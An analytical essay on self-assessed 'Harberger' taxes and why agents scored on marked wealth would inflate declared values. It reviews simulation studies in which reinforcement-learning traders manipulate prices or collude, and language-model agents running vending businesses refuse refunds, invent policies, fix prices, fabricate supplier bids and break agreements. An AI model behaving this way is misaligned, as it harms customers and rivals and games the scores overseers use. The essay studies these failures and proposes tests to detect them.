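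Denmark collected a toll from ships passing through the Sound, the strait between what are now Denmark and Sweden, until 1857. From the sixteenth century, part of the toll was a small percentage of the cargo's value, which the captain declared. The Danish king had the right to buy the cargo at the declared value. A captain who declared half the true value saved a fraction of a per cent in toll but risked losing half the value of the cargo. How often the king used this right is less clear.

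American racecourses still use a version of the rule. In a claiming race, anyone licensed to do so can buy any of the horses at a price fixed before the start. An owner who enters a good horse in a race with a low claiming price will probably win the prize but have to sell the horse for less than it is worth.

The economist Arnold Harberger proposed the rule as a property tax in 1965. *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* (Posner and Weyl, 2017) says he wanted to help developing countries whose governments were too weak to value property themselves. The Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen had suggested something similar early in the 20th century.

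### Which price the owner declares

Suppose an asset is worth v to its owner, who declares a price p. Each year the owner pays a charge of t on every pound of p. The chance that someone buys the asset during the year is h(p), which falls as p rises. The owner may also gain from the declared price itself, for example through a bonus, and r is what each declared pound is worth to the owner per year. The owner chooses p to maximise

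(r − t)p + h(p)(p − v)

The first term is the reward for a high price minus the charge on that price. The second is the chance of a sale times the owner's profit from the sale, which is negative if p is below v.

Raising p by a pound adds r in reward and costs t in charges. It also brings in another pound if the asset sells, which is worth h(p) on average. Some buyers will drop out, but at p = v the owner makes no profit on a sale, so losing a few buyers costs nothing. The owner therefore declares the true value if the other three effects cancel:

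t = r + h(v)

When r is zero, the charge should equal the turnover rate, which is the chance of a sale at the owner's true value. In Posner and Weyl's example, both are 30 per cent. An owner who raises the price by a dollar gains 30 cents on average from buyers but pays 30 cents more in charges.

To see what happens at other rates, suppose a workshop is worth £100,000 to its owner. At that price, the yearly chance of a sale is 10 per cent. The chance falls by one percentage point for every £10,000 added to the price, and reaches zero at £200,000.

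| Reward r | Charge t | Best price to declare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | £150,000 |
| 0 | 5% | £125,000 |
| 0 | 10% | £100,000 |
| 0 | 15% | £75,000 |
| 2% | 10% | £110,000 |
| 2% | 12% | £100,000 |
| 12% | 10% | No limit |

The authority that sets the charge doesn't know h(v), but Posner and Weyl suggest repeatedly setting the charge to the observed turnover rate until the two agree. This works in the example if r is zero. With no charge, 5 per cent of such workshops sell each year. A 5 per cent charge raises turnover to 7.5 per cent, a 7.5 per cent charge raises it to 8.75 per cent, and the process settles at 10 per cent. Real owners value similar workshops differently, so no single rate is exactly right for all of them. Owners in a very narrow category of assets might also overprice on purpose to reduce turnover, and therefore their future charge.

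### Taiwan's landowners

The best evidence on how owners behave comes from Taiwan. From 1954 to 1977, landowners there declared the value of their land, and the government used that value both to tax them and to compensate them if it took the land. Chang (2012), in *Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation*, found that most owners declared less than the market value. Chang attributes this mainly to the chance of losing the land, which was much lower than the tax rate.

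The formula predicts the same thing. If the tax is 2 per cent and the yearly chance of losing the land is 0.1 per cent, an owner who cuts the declared value by £1,000 saves £20 a year and gives up £1 of expected compensation. In Harberger's version any buyer can force a sale, so that chance is much higher. Taiwan's experience is therefore good evidence that owners respond to the two rates, but weaker evidence about how well the full rule would work.

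Chang has since argued that statistical models can probably value property better than human appraisers do.

Trials of the full rule have been small. In 2019 the artist Simon de la Rouviere sold a digital artwork, *This Artwork Is Always On Sale*, on these terms. *Unihedge* (2021) proposed applying the rule to positions in a prediction market.

### An owner that wants a high number

In Taiwan, owners who declared a high value paid more tax and had little to gain. But a fund manager who earns 2 per cent a year on the declared value of the fund has an r of 2 per cent. In the workshop example, this raises the right charge from 10 to 12 per cent, because the charge must also offset the fee. The manager must pay the charge personally, because t is zero for the manager if the fund's investors pay it.

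When r is larger than t, the owner has no best price. Nobody will buy the workshop for more than £200,000, so above that price every extra pound declared earns r and costs t. In the last row of the table, the owner gains 2 pence a year from each extra pound, however high the price.

An agent that cares only about its marked wealth is harder still to restrain. If nobody buys the workshop, the accounts show it at p. If somebody does, the accounts show p in cash. After the charge, its score is the same in both cases:

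Score = (1 − t)p

The agent doesn't mind losing the workshop at the price it has declared, however low, so the true value v no longer affects what it declares, and no charge gives it a reason to declare v. It does best by declaring the largest number the form accepts if the charge is below 100 per cent, and zero if the charge is above 100 per cent.

The duty to sell deters owners from naming too low a price, because they might lose something they want to keep. Only the charge deters them from naming too high a price. This agent ignores the duty to sell.

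Overstating a value is cheaper if the owner does it only briefly. Posner and Weyl suggest letting owners change their prices at any time, with the charge building up continuously. An agent scored once a year could then declare $1 billion on the scoring day alone, at a cost of about $192,000 if the charge is 7 per cent a year. Fixing the price for the whole year would raise the cost to $70 million, still far less than the $1 billion added to the agent's score.

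A lottery can remove the need to estimate h(v). *Taxation and Valuation* describes a scheme in which the owner posts a price and pays about 2 per cent of it a year. Each year there is a 2.5 per cent chance that the tax authority takes an option to buy the property at that price and auctions the option. If the price is below the best outside offer, someone will use the option, so each extra pound on the price costs the owner £0.02 a year and brings in £0.025 on average. Above the best offer, an extra pound still costs £0.02 but brings in nothing. The owner therefore sets the price at the best outside offer, and would still do so with an r of up to 2 per cent, but an agent with an r of 1 would keep raising the price.

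*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) discusses a gentler way to balance two motives in American property tax. Homeowners want a low assessment when they pay tax but a high appraisal when they sell or borrow. Tying assessments to appraisals and sale prices would make these motives counteract each other, although tax bills might jump after a sale and discourage people from moving. In that proposal, the values come from appraisers and buyers. If owners declared the values themselves with no duty to sell, h would be zero, and they would choose the highest or lowest value they could, depending on whether r or t was larger.

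### Making the agent buy at its own price

A designer could also require the agent to buy the same asset from anyone at the price it declares. Dealers in financial markets similarly quote prices for both buying and selling, though their buying price is slightly lower.

Suppose an agent holds $4,000 in cash and 1,000 shares worth $6 each. It declares a price of $10 per share, which raises its score from $10,000 to $14,000. Other shareholders sell to it at $10, and after buying 400 shares it has no cash left to pay the next seller. Its score is still $14,000, because the new shares are also valued at $10. If the rules ignore a price that the agent can't honour, its shares are valued at $6 again and its score falls to $8,400, which is $1,600 less than if it had declared $6 from the start.

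The threat is weaker if the agent only has to buy a limited quantity. Suppose the agent owns Q units with a true value of m each and declares a value of p. It then has to buy k units, which the designer immediately resells for m.

Gain from overstatement = (p − m)(Q − k)

The agent gains by overstating the value unless other people can deliver at least as many units as the agent owns. If the agent owns more than half the supply, they can't do this unless someone creates more units. For example, Max Fosh could have promised to buy every outside share in his company for £50 each, and it would have cost him only £50 because there was just one.

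Two-sided quotes also fail for unique assets. Nobody else owns the agent's workshop, so nobody can sell it to the agent. The designer could make the agent buy any similar workshop at the declared price, but sellers would offer the worst ones, such as those with leaking roofs, and an honest owner would have to declare a low price to avoid overpaying for them.

Shared ownership can balance the incentives to overstate and understate a value, because each owner may end up as either buyer or seller. Posner and Weyl describe two partners splitting up a business. Each submits a bid, and the higher bidder buys the other's share at the average of the two bids. Suppose one partner owns 60 per cent and has a 60 per cent chance of winning. If they bid too high, they have a 60 per cent chance of overpaying for the other 40 per cent of the business and a 40 per cent chance of receiving too much for their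 own 60 per cent. The two effects cancel, so the partner bids what the business is worth to them.

If an agent is scored on its wealth, an outsider could own part of each unique asset, with the right to sell that part to the agent at the price the agent declares. The arithmetic is the same as with shares, so the outsider would need to own at least half of the asset to make overstating its value unprofitable.

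### What the charge does to investment

A charge high enough to make owners declare honest values also discourages them from improving their property. In Posner and Weyl's example, an owner can spend $75,000 to raise an asset's value from $100,000 to $200,000. A 30 per cent charge takes $30,000 of the gain, which leaves $70,000, so the owner doesn't invest. With a 10 per cent charge, the owner keeps $90,000 and invests.

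If turnover is 30 per cent, a 10 per cent charge reduces overpricing by about a third. The loss from missed sales grows with the square of the overpricing, so cutting overpricing by a third removes five ninths of that loss. The loss from missed investment grows with the square of the charge, so a 10 per cent charge causes about a ninth of the investment loss that a 30 per cent charge would.

The economists Glen Weyl and Anthony Zhang had developed the underlying theory, and their *Ownership of the Means of Production* (2016) proposed such taxes for publicly owned natural resources, among other assets. Drawing on a later version of this work, Posner and Weyl report that in most calibrations the tax achieves 70 to 90 per cent of the largest possible gain from moving assets to better users. Lost investment cancels 10 to 20 per cent of the gain. A tax of about 2.5 per cent a year is nearly optimal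 for a wide range of assets. Posner and Weyl prefer a rate closer to 7 per cent, which is about the turnover rate for business assets, because of the other uses of the revenue. These figures come from a model, and Posner and Weyl acknowledge that only empirical evidence can show how well the system would work.

Requiring owners to sell at their self-declared values is meant to get assets to the people who can use them best. Prices that are somewhat too high do little harm to that aim, but a wealth score needs accurate prices. In the workshop example, a charge set at 2.5/7 of turnover would produce a declared price of about £132,000, almost a third too high.

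The charge also lowers the value it is meant to measure. If an asset produces £5,000 a year for ever and the interest rate is 5 per cent, it is worth £100,000. With a permanent 10 per cent annual charge on its value, it is worth only £5,000/0.15, or about £33,000. Posner and Weyl expect charges of 5 to 10 per cent to cut the value of private capital by 50 to 75 per cent. They also want lower rates for assets that seldom change hands, such as heirlooms. An agent scored on declared values would then prefer assets with low charges, even if they produced no more income.

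*Depreciating Licenses* (Weyl and Zhang, 2021) replaces the declared price with an auction. The design is for assets such as fishing rights and radio spectrum. In each period the owner of a licence loses a fraction τ of it to the authority, which then auctions the whole licence. If the owner makes the highest bid, they pay τ times the second-highest bid to buy back the lost fraction. If someone else wins, the old owner receives 1 − τ of the second-highest bid.

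The owner now receives only 1 − τ of the benefit of any improvement, so it invests less, but it also has less reason to overbid. Weyl and Zhang prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best τ is strictly between 0 and 1. In their illustrative example it is about 0.34. At that rate, investment and overbidding both fall by about a third, and the total benefit rises by about 2 per cent. The incentive to invest falls most for slow projects. For an improvement that pays off five periods later, it is only 0.66⁶, or about 8 per cent, of its normal level.

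A wealth score shouldn't use the owner's bid from such an auction, because an owner that wins pays according to the next bid and could raise its own without paying more. The designer could use the best competing bid instead, but a friendly bidder could inflate that, and each extra pound would cost the owner only τ.

*Redesigning Spectrum Licenses to Encourage Innovation and Investment* (Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang, 2017) suggested these licences for part of the 3.5 GHz band in the United States. The American regulator instead auctioned ordinary ten-year renewable licences in 2020. A more recent paper, *Mobile Spectrum Renewals* (Ihle and Khatri), also warns against high charges. It models a regulator that commits to a renewal fee before mobile operators invest, and finds that a fee below the full market value can increase investment and make society better off, because other people receive some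 of the investment's benefit.

### Things that belong together

Separate declarations can overstate the total value of assets that are worth more together. Posner and Weyl imagine a painting in three panels, worth $10 million as a set but only $1 million each separately. Losing any panel would ruin the set, so the owner has to declare about $9 million for each. Someone who would pay $11 million for the whole painting faces a price of $27 million. A wealth score that adds up the declarations would also count the $10 million painting as $27 million.

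Their solution is to let owners list the set as one item. They think owners would rarely bundle things without good reason, because a raider could buy an underpriced bundle and sell off the parts, and because owners who charge more than their true value want to make sales. That is reasonable for a household, but a very large agent could list everything it owns as one item at $500 billion, and few buyers, if any, could raise the money. Its h would then be close to zero at any price near the true value, so the duty to sell would hardly matter. A designer would have to limit the size of bundles, and therefore decide which things belong together.

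### Hostile buyers and poor owners

Some readers worried that rich people would use the rule to torment their enemies by buying their jewellery. Posner and Weyl reply that charges on such things would be very low, so the owner could afford to declare a high price and would be fully compensated by a sale. This works only if the owner declares at least the true value, which most landowners in Taiwan did not do.

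Businesses face a more serious danger. If a rival would gain $20 million from shutting down the factory for a year, it would pay $10 million for the press. To deter the rival, the factory has to declare more than $20 million and pay the charge on that amount. Posner and Weyl would allow a few months before the buyer takes possession, which gives the factory time to order another press but doesn't stop the purchase.

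A duty to sell would also make it easier to corner a market. Posner and Weyl see it as an advantage that a property developer could buy a whole area without alerting the owners. A trader could buy most of a city's wheat in the same way before anyone raised their price. The trader would then have to declare a price and pay tax on it, but at 7 per cent a year, squeezing short sellers for a month would cost only about 0.6 per cent of that price.

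For people with little money, the rule can mean losing their home. *Should we move to self-assessed property taxation?* (2017), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes the rule as forcing people to value their property at what they would pay for it, when they think in terms of what they would accept. A family that would refuse £300,000 for its house may be able to afford the charge on a declared value of only £100,000. The Cato Institute's *Radical Markets*, a review of the book in which Posner and Weyl developed their idea, calls this part of the proposal "horrific". It also argues that most houses, cars and shares have close substitutes, so their owners have little monopoly power to remove.

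Posner and Weyl answer that houses would be much cheaper. If a 10 per cent charge lowered prices by two thirds, the yearly payment would be a little over 3 per cent of today's price, compared with about 6 per cent for property tax and a mortgage on a typical American house. More people could then afford to buy, and insurance could cover the charge in exchange for a share of any gain. This is a good answer for someone who rents today, but a pensioner who has paid off the mortgage would pay more each year and own a less valuable house. Posner and Weyl say the government could use some of the revenue to compensate such owners.

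### Buyers who agree not to buy

The duty to sell works only if someone is willing to buy at the declared price. Posner and Weyl consider an asset with only one plausible buyer. The owner and the buyer could agree on a low declared price, share the saving on the charge, and settle privately on a higher price if the buyer ever wants the asset. They think such deals are fragile, because the buyer can break the agreement and buy the asset at the low price.

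Under a two-sided quote, the agents would instead conspire not to sell to one another. If several agents hold the same token and all are scored on its price, they can all declare $10 for a token worth $6. Any of them could break the agreement and sell a token for $4 more than it is worth. That will tempt agents that want money, but not agents that care only about their scores, because $10 in cash adds no more to the score than a token marked at $10.

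## What trading and business agents have done under a wealth objective

The agents in the last few sections were hypothetical, but researchers have also put real learning agents into simulated markets. What these experiments can show depends on how the researchers score the agents. A *cash-scored* test counts the money an agent has left after closing out its holdings. A *mark-scored* test also counts unsold holdings at their current price. In a cash-scored test, a high price for a holding benefits the agent only if somebody pays it.

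### Trading for profit

In an early experiment, reported in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2022), Megan Shearer, Gabriel Rauterberg and Michael Wellman gave one trader claims whose payout depended on a benchmark computed from trades. The other traders followed simple rules and had no stake in the benchmark. The researchers trained the first trader by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn more reward. Its reward was its combined profit from trading and the claims. It learned to trade at a loss to move the benchmark, and gained more on its claims than it lost in the market.

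*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) leaves out the claims. Its agent trades one asset for 21 steps and must start and end with no holdings, so any profit must come from the agent's own effect on the price. There are no other traders, and the price is set by a formula for the effect of the agent's orders, plus random noise.

The formula has the same weakness as the earlier square-root example, but the weakness is more severe. An order ten times as large moves the price only about 26 per cent further. The agent ended up with the strategy from that example, buying in each of the first 20 steps and selling everything in the last. Tsaknaki and colleagues then tested the trained agent 1,000 times at each of three levels of volatility.

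| Volatility | Average final cash | Standard deviation | Clearly above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 | 0.0005 | 0.0051 | Yes |
| 0.0030 | 0.0005 | 0.0077 | Yes |
| 0.0168 | 0.0011 | 0.0434 | No |

The agent probably learned a profitable strategy even at high volatility, but 1,000 tests were too few to show it. The standard deviation is about 2.6 times the volatility in every row of the table, as it would be if the agent had learned the same trades each time. In this model, volatility doesn't change what a fixed set of trades earns on average. Detecting an average profit of 0.0005 at high volatility would take about 30,000 tests.

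Tsaknaki and colleagues compared the agent with a method that knew the correct price formula but had to estimate its parameters. When it estimated them from 500 simulated orders, the same number as the agent's training episodes, the method lost money on average at every level of volatility. With 5,000 orders, it beat the agent at low volatility but not at intermediate volatility. An optimiser that knew the parameters exactly made about five times the agent's profit at both levels.

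The training reward makes the result harder to interpret. As printed, the reward at each step adds the value of what the agent buys and subtracts the value of what it sells, which is the reverse of how trades change its cash. The agent therefore has a reason to keep buying even when no profit is available, and the rule that it must end with no holdings then forces one large sale. When the researchers reversed the sign, the agent sold first and bought back at the end, which is equally profitable in this market. The tests do count cash, but the agent may have found a profitable pattern without searching for profit.

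*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) describes an agent that traded a single company's stock for 2,000 days alongside 20,000 simulated small investors, most of whom tended to buy after the price rose and sell after it fell. The agent started with enough cash to buy a quarter of the freely traded shares at the opening price. An evolutionary algorithm trained it by trying many variants and building on those with the highest returns.

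The trained agent repeated a four-phase cycle. It bought shares for about 26 days, spent 38 days pushing up the price by buying and selling at the same time, sold its shares over the next 130 days, and waited about 28 days for the price to settle. Over 20 runs, this one agent returned 37.7 per cent on average and 51 per cent at best. A strategy of buying as much as possible and never selling lost 33.4 per cent.

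The agent didn't invent trading with itself, because the researchers had built in that option. Its earnings didn't depend on these wash trades moving the price either, since the same agent earned slightly more when the researchers removed that effect. The main training run appears to have included a bonus for completing cycles, but an agent retrained without the bonus still completed 6 to 11 of them.

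The profit seems to have come mostly from the pricing formula and not from investors whom the agent had misled. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the small investors' herding produced less than 1 per cent as much demand as the agent's orders, and in a simplified version of their model, the cycle continued without any herding. The cycle disappeared from the simplified model when they replaced the square-root price impact with a linear one.

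The agent's final return appears to include unsold shares at the market price, so its score depended, at least formally, on that price. The agent could have raised the price by buying heavily in the last few days, which it could identify from a day counter, but the averages show no sign that it did. Its realised profit averaged 43.8 per cent, more than its total return, so the shares it still held at the end apparently lowered its score.

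### Learning not to compete

Several agents in the same market can also make money by limiting their trades. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2024) extends Kyle's model to include several speculators who know what the asset is worth. They trade repeatedly with a market maker, random traders and investors who pay no attention to news. In models of this kind, the profit on a purchase is the asset's true value minus the price paid. Pushing up the price therefore lowers a buyer's profit, and the speculators would earn more if they all bought less.

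The speculators learned to collude without communicating. Each used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how profitable each action has been in each situation. When there was little random trading and other investors left prices some way from the true value, the speculators learned to punish aggressive trading. If one of them traded too aggressively, the price moved too far, and the others then traded aggressively too, which cut everyone's profits.

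When random trading was heavy, the speculators held back from large trades because of a learning error. If a speculator makes a large purchase and loses a lot because random buyers happened to push up the price, it seldom tries that action again, so it doesn't find out that the loss was bad luck. If it wins a lot by luck, it repeats the action until its estimate of the average profit is about right. Over time, it abandons too many large trades. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

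*AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein's 2026 paper for the European Central Bank, describes newer work by the same team on algorithms that can plan ahead. The algorithms trade in a market that also contains momentum traders, who buy because the price has gone up. When the asset's true value rises, the algorithms together push the price well above it, then sell as it comes back down. They profit because other buyers follow them, which is also how buying to raise a price can be profitable in theory.

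These results will carry over to real markets only if the simulated market maker and momentum traders resemble real ones. Goldstein thinks the results should carry over because an algorithm can't distinguish a laboratory from a real market. This is too optimistic, since it only suggests that the algorithm may well behave the same way in both. Dou and colleagues were more careful in 2024, when they called their study qualitative and a proof of concept.

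### Language models that trade and run businesses

In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) built an exchange for ten agents that all ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. The agents could trade existing crypto assets, send messages and launch their own tokens. The researchers told the "whale", an agent with $500,000, to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small buyers and plan an exit. They told the promoter to build enthusiasm and leave early, and gave the small traders a habit of trusting confident messages. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, because they assigned these roles, the experiment can't show whether a model would think of such a scheme by itself.

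In the run that Li and colleagues describe in most detail, the whale launched a token called MOON and kept about 35 million tokens. The promoter publicly predicted a threefold to fivefold price rise. A small trader, citing the promoter's analysis, bought 1.8 million tokens for about $4,000 and sold half of them one round later. The whale's holding fell to zero in round 53 of 72. Li and colleagues don't claim that anyone lost money as a result, and the small trader seems to have got its $4,000 back from the half it sold. The agents' final rankings barely correlated between repeat runs, so this run is little evidence of how profitable such a plan usually is.

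This market scored agents on the marked value of their portfolios. At the average price the small trader paid, the whale's tokens would have been worth about $79,000, although all the buyers together, including the whale, had put only about $21,000 into the market for them. Li and colleagues had anticipated this Max Fosh problem. To prevent unlimited paper wealth, they capped the value of each agent's holding of a new token according to the depth of the token's *pool*, the stock of tokens and dollars that traders buy from and sell to.

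To see how the cap works, suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000, so the price is $1. Every trade keeps the product of the two amounts constant. An agent owns another 10,000 tokens and has $1,000 in cash. It spends all its cash on tokens, which leaves 500 tokens and $2,000 in the pool and raises the price to $4.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's tokens | 10,000 | 10,500 |
| Score without a cap | $11,000 | $42,000 |
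| Score with the cap | $2,000 | $2,000 |

In a pool like this, the cap equals the dollars in the pool, so the agent gains nothing from the purchase. The cap is a rough estimate of realisable value. It is quite accurate for a big holder, since selling all 10,000 tokens at the start would have raised $909, but it overstates what smaller holders could raise. An agent's 1,000 tokens would be valued at $1,000 but would sell for only $500. Li and colleagues' exchange also let agents concentrate a pool's money in a narrow range of prices, and the cap can then exceed the dollars in the pool.

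Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs, an AI safety company, to have 20 commercial models each run a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500 and a few snacks. The models were told to maximise profit, and their instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct, according to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*. In some experiments a model ran its business alone, and in others four models competed and could email one another.

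Some agents refused refunds by calling defects normal, or invented company policies to avoid processing returns. Others fixed prices with competitors. Three formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one discovered that another was undercutting the agreed prices. The simulation also charged agents for the text they processed, and some began to ignore refund requests to avoid that charge.

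Newer models have behaved similarly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average balance of $11,182 while making up supplier bids in a competitive vending simulation that Andon Labs ran in July 2026. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its competitors. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had earlier persuaded its competitors to agree on a minimum price and then immediately undercut them.

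Refusing refunds and fixing prices raised the agents' real purchasing power within the simulation, at customers' expense. This is good evidence that capable models will harm others for profit when nobody forbids it. But a vending business owns little except snacks and cash, so its manager has few assets whose valuations it could inflate.

### AI-branded tokens

Investors have put money into projects that claim to let AI invest for them. Many of these projects sell a token to the public and keep a *treasury*, a wallet of assets that the AI is supposed to manage. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) examined 11 treasuries and the 925,323 wallets that had held their projects' tokens. By the end of February 2026, the treasuries were $34.3 million ahead, counting both realised and paper gains, while the token holders had lost a combined $191.7 million. The top 1 per cent of the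 profitable wallets had made 81.4 per cent of all the gains.

The losses were very uneven. The median holder lost less than $30 in every project, but one project, Aiccelerate DAO, accounts for about $166 million of the total (its average loss multiplied by its number of wallets), although it had fewer than 10,000 wallets. One of those wallets lost $56.7 million. Yu and colleagues couldn't distinguish tokens that people bought from tokens they received free, and treated both as purchases at the day's price. Some of the largest losses may therefore be losses of paper wealth, not of money that anyone had paid.

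The treasury gains may be overstated too. Yu and colleagues valued the treasuries at market prices, but the treasuries held many small tokens that would be hard to sell in quantity. Three treasuries, including that of the largest project, ai16z, had their own project's token among their three biggest holdings, much as Alameda held FTT.

At their peak, ai16z's tokens had a market value of $2.7 billion, about 118 times the most its treasury ever held. Yu and colleagues report ratios above 10,000 for two other projects, Axelrod and Vader AI. Their listed peak values support this for Axelrod, whose tokens reached $22.7 million while its treasury never held more than $2,244. The same calculation gives about 5,200 for Vader AI, though the ratio could have been higher on a particular day.

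It is unclear how much of this an AI did. In a separate survey of ten projects, only three actively traded with pooled money. Even when the trades were public, Yu and colleagues couldn't verify whether software had made them or a person had approved each one. ai16z's developers told them that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight.

Two of the three researchers work at Pantera Capital, which invests in crypto, and the third works at Ava Labs, a blockchain company. Their employers benefit if people believe the losses reflect an immature market that better standards could improve. Still, the numbers make the industry look bad. They are good evidence that a token's price can diverge from the value of the assets behind it, but weak evidence about what an AI system does when someone scores it on wealth.

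### How to test for inflated marks

The experiments differ in whether an agent could have raised its score with a false mark.

| Experiment | What the score counted | Could a false mark raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman | Profit on trades and claims | Only by changing what the claims paid |
| Tsaknaki and colleagues | In the tests, cash after selling everything | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Portfolio value on the last day | Yes |
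| Dou and colleagues | Profit compared with the asset's true value | No |
| Li and colleagues | Portfolio value after each turn | Yes, up to the cap |
| Soltes and Jung | A year's profit from a vending business | Hardly |

Most of these studies therefore show agents learning to manipulate prices for profit in markets where the pricing formula or the other traders made that possible. Li and colleagues' market comes closest to testing whether an agent would instead inflate its marks and never sell, but they instructed their whale to sell, and the cap removed much of the reward for a false mark.

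A direct test would need a market where manipulating the price earns no cash, such as the earlier example with linear price impact, in which each 100,000 shares traded moves the price by $1. Researchers could train two copies of the same agent that differ only in how they are scored, each starting with a million shares at $10 and $2 million in cash. The first agent's score would be its marked wealth on the last day, and the second's would be its cash after a forced sale of all its shares. Buying 100,000 more shares would add $1.05 million to the first agent's score and nothing to the second's. With a small fee on each trade, buying would lower the second agent's score. If only the first agent learned to buy, the difference in scoring would be the cause.

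A third agent, also scored on marks but with only 200 shares and $2,000, should learn to leave the price alone, because it could gain less than a dollar and would have to pay the fee. The researchers could then repeat the test with price impact that disappears overnight. The first agent's purchase would then cost it $50,000 in real wealth, so if it still bought just before the scoring date, it would be giving up real wealth to raise its score.

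Language models need to be tested without assigned roles. The instructions could describe an ordinary company treasury that holds a large stake in a thinly traded token, ask the model to increase the company's wealth, and state how and when the company measures it. Some models would be told that the company values the token at its market price on the reporting date, and others that it counts the proceeds from selling the token. If models bought more of the token before the reporting date only under the first rule, they would be responding to the use of the market price.

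An agent scored on marked wealth might well learn this faster than the agents above learned to manipulate prices for cash. A purchase that lifts the mark raises marked wealth immediately, whereas a scheme for cash pays nothing until the agent sells. Zhou and colleagues' agent spent about 64 trading days of each cycle, roughly three months, buying and pushing up the price before it started to sell. The test would take little compute, since Zhou and colleagues trained their agent in about four and a half hours on a single graphics processor.
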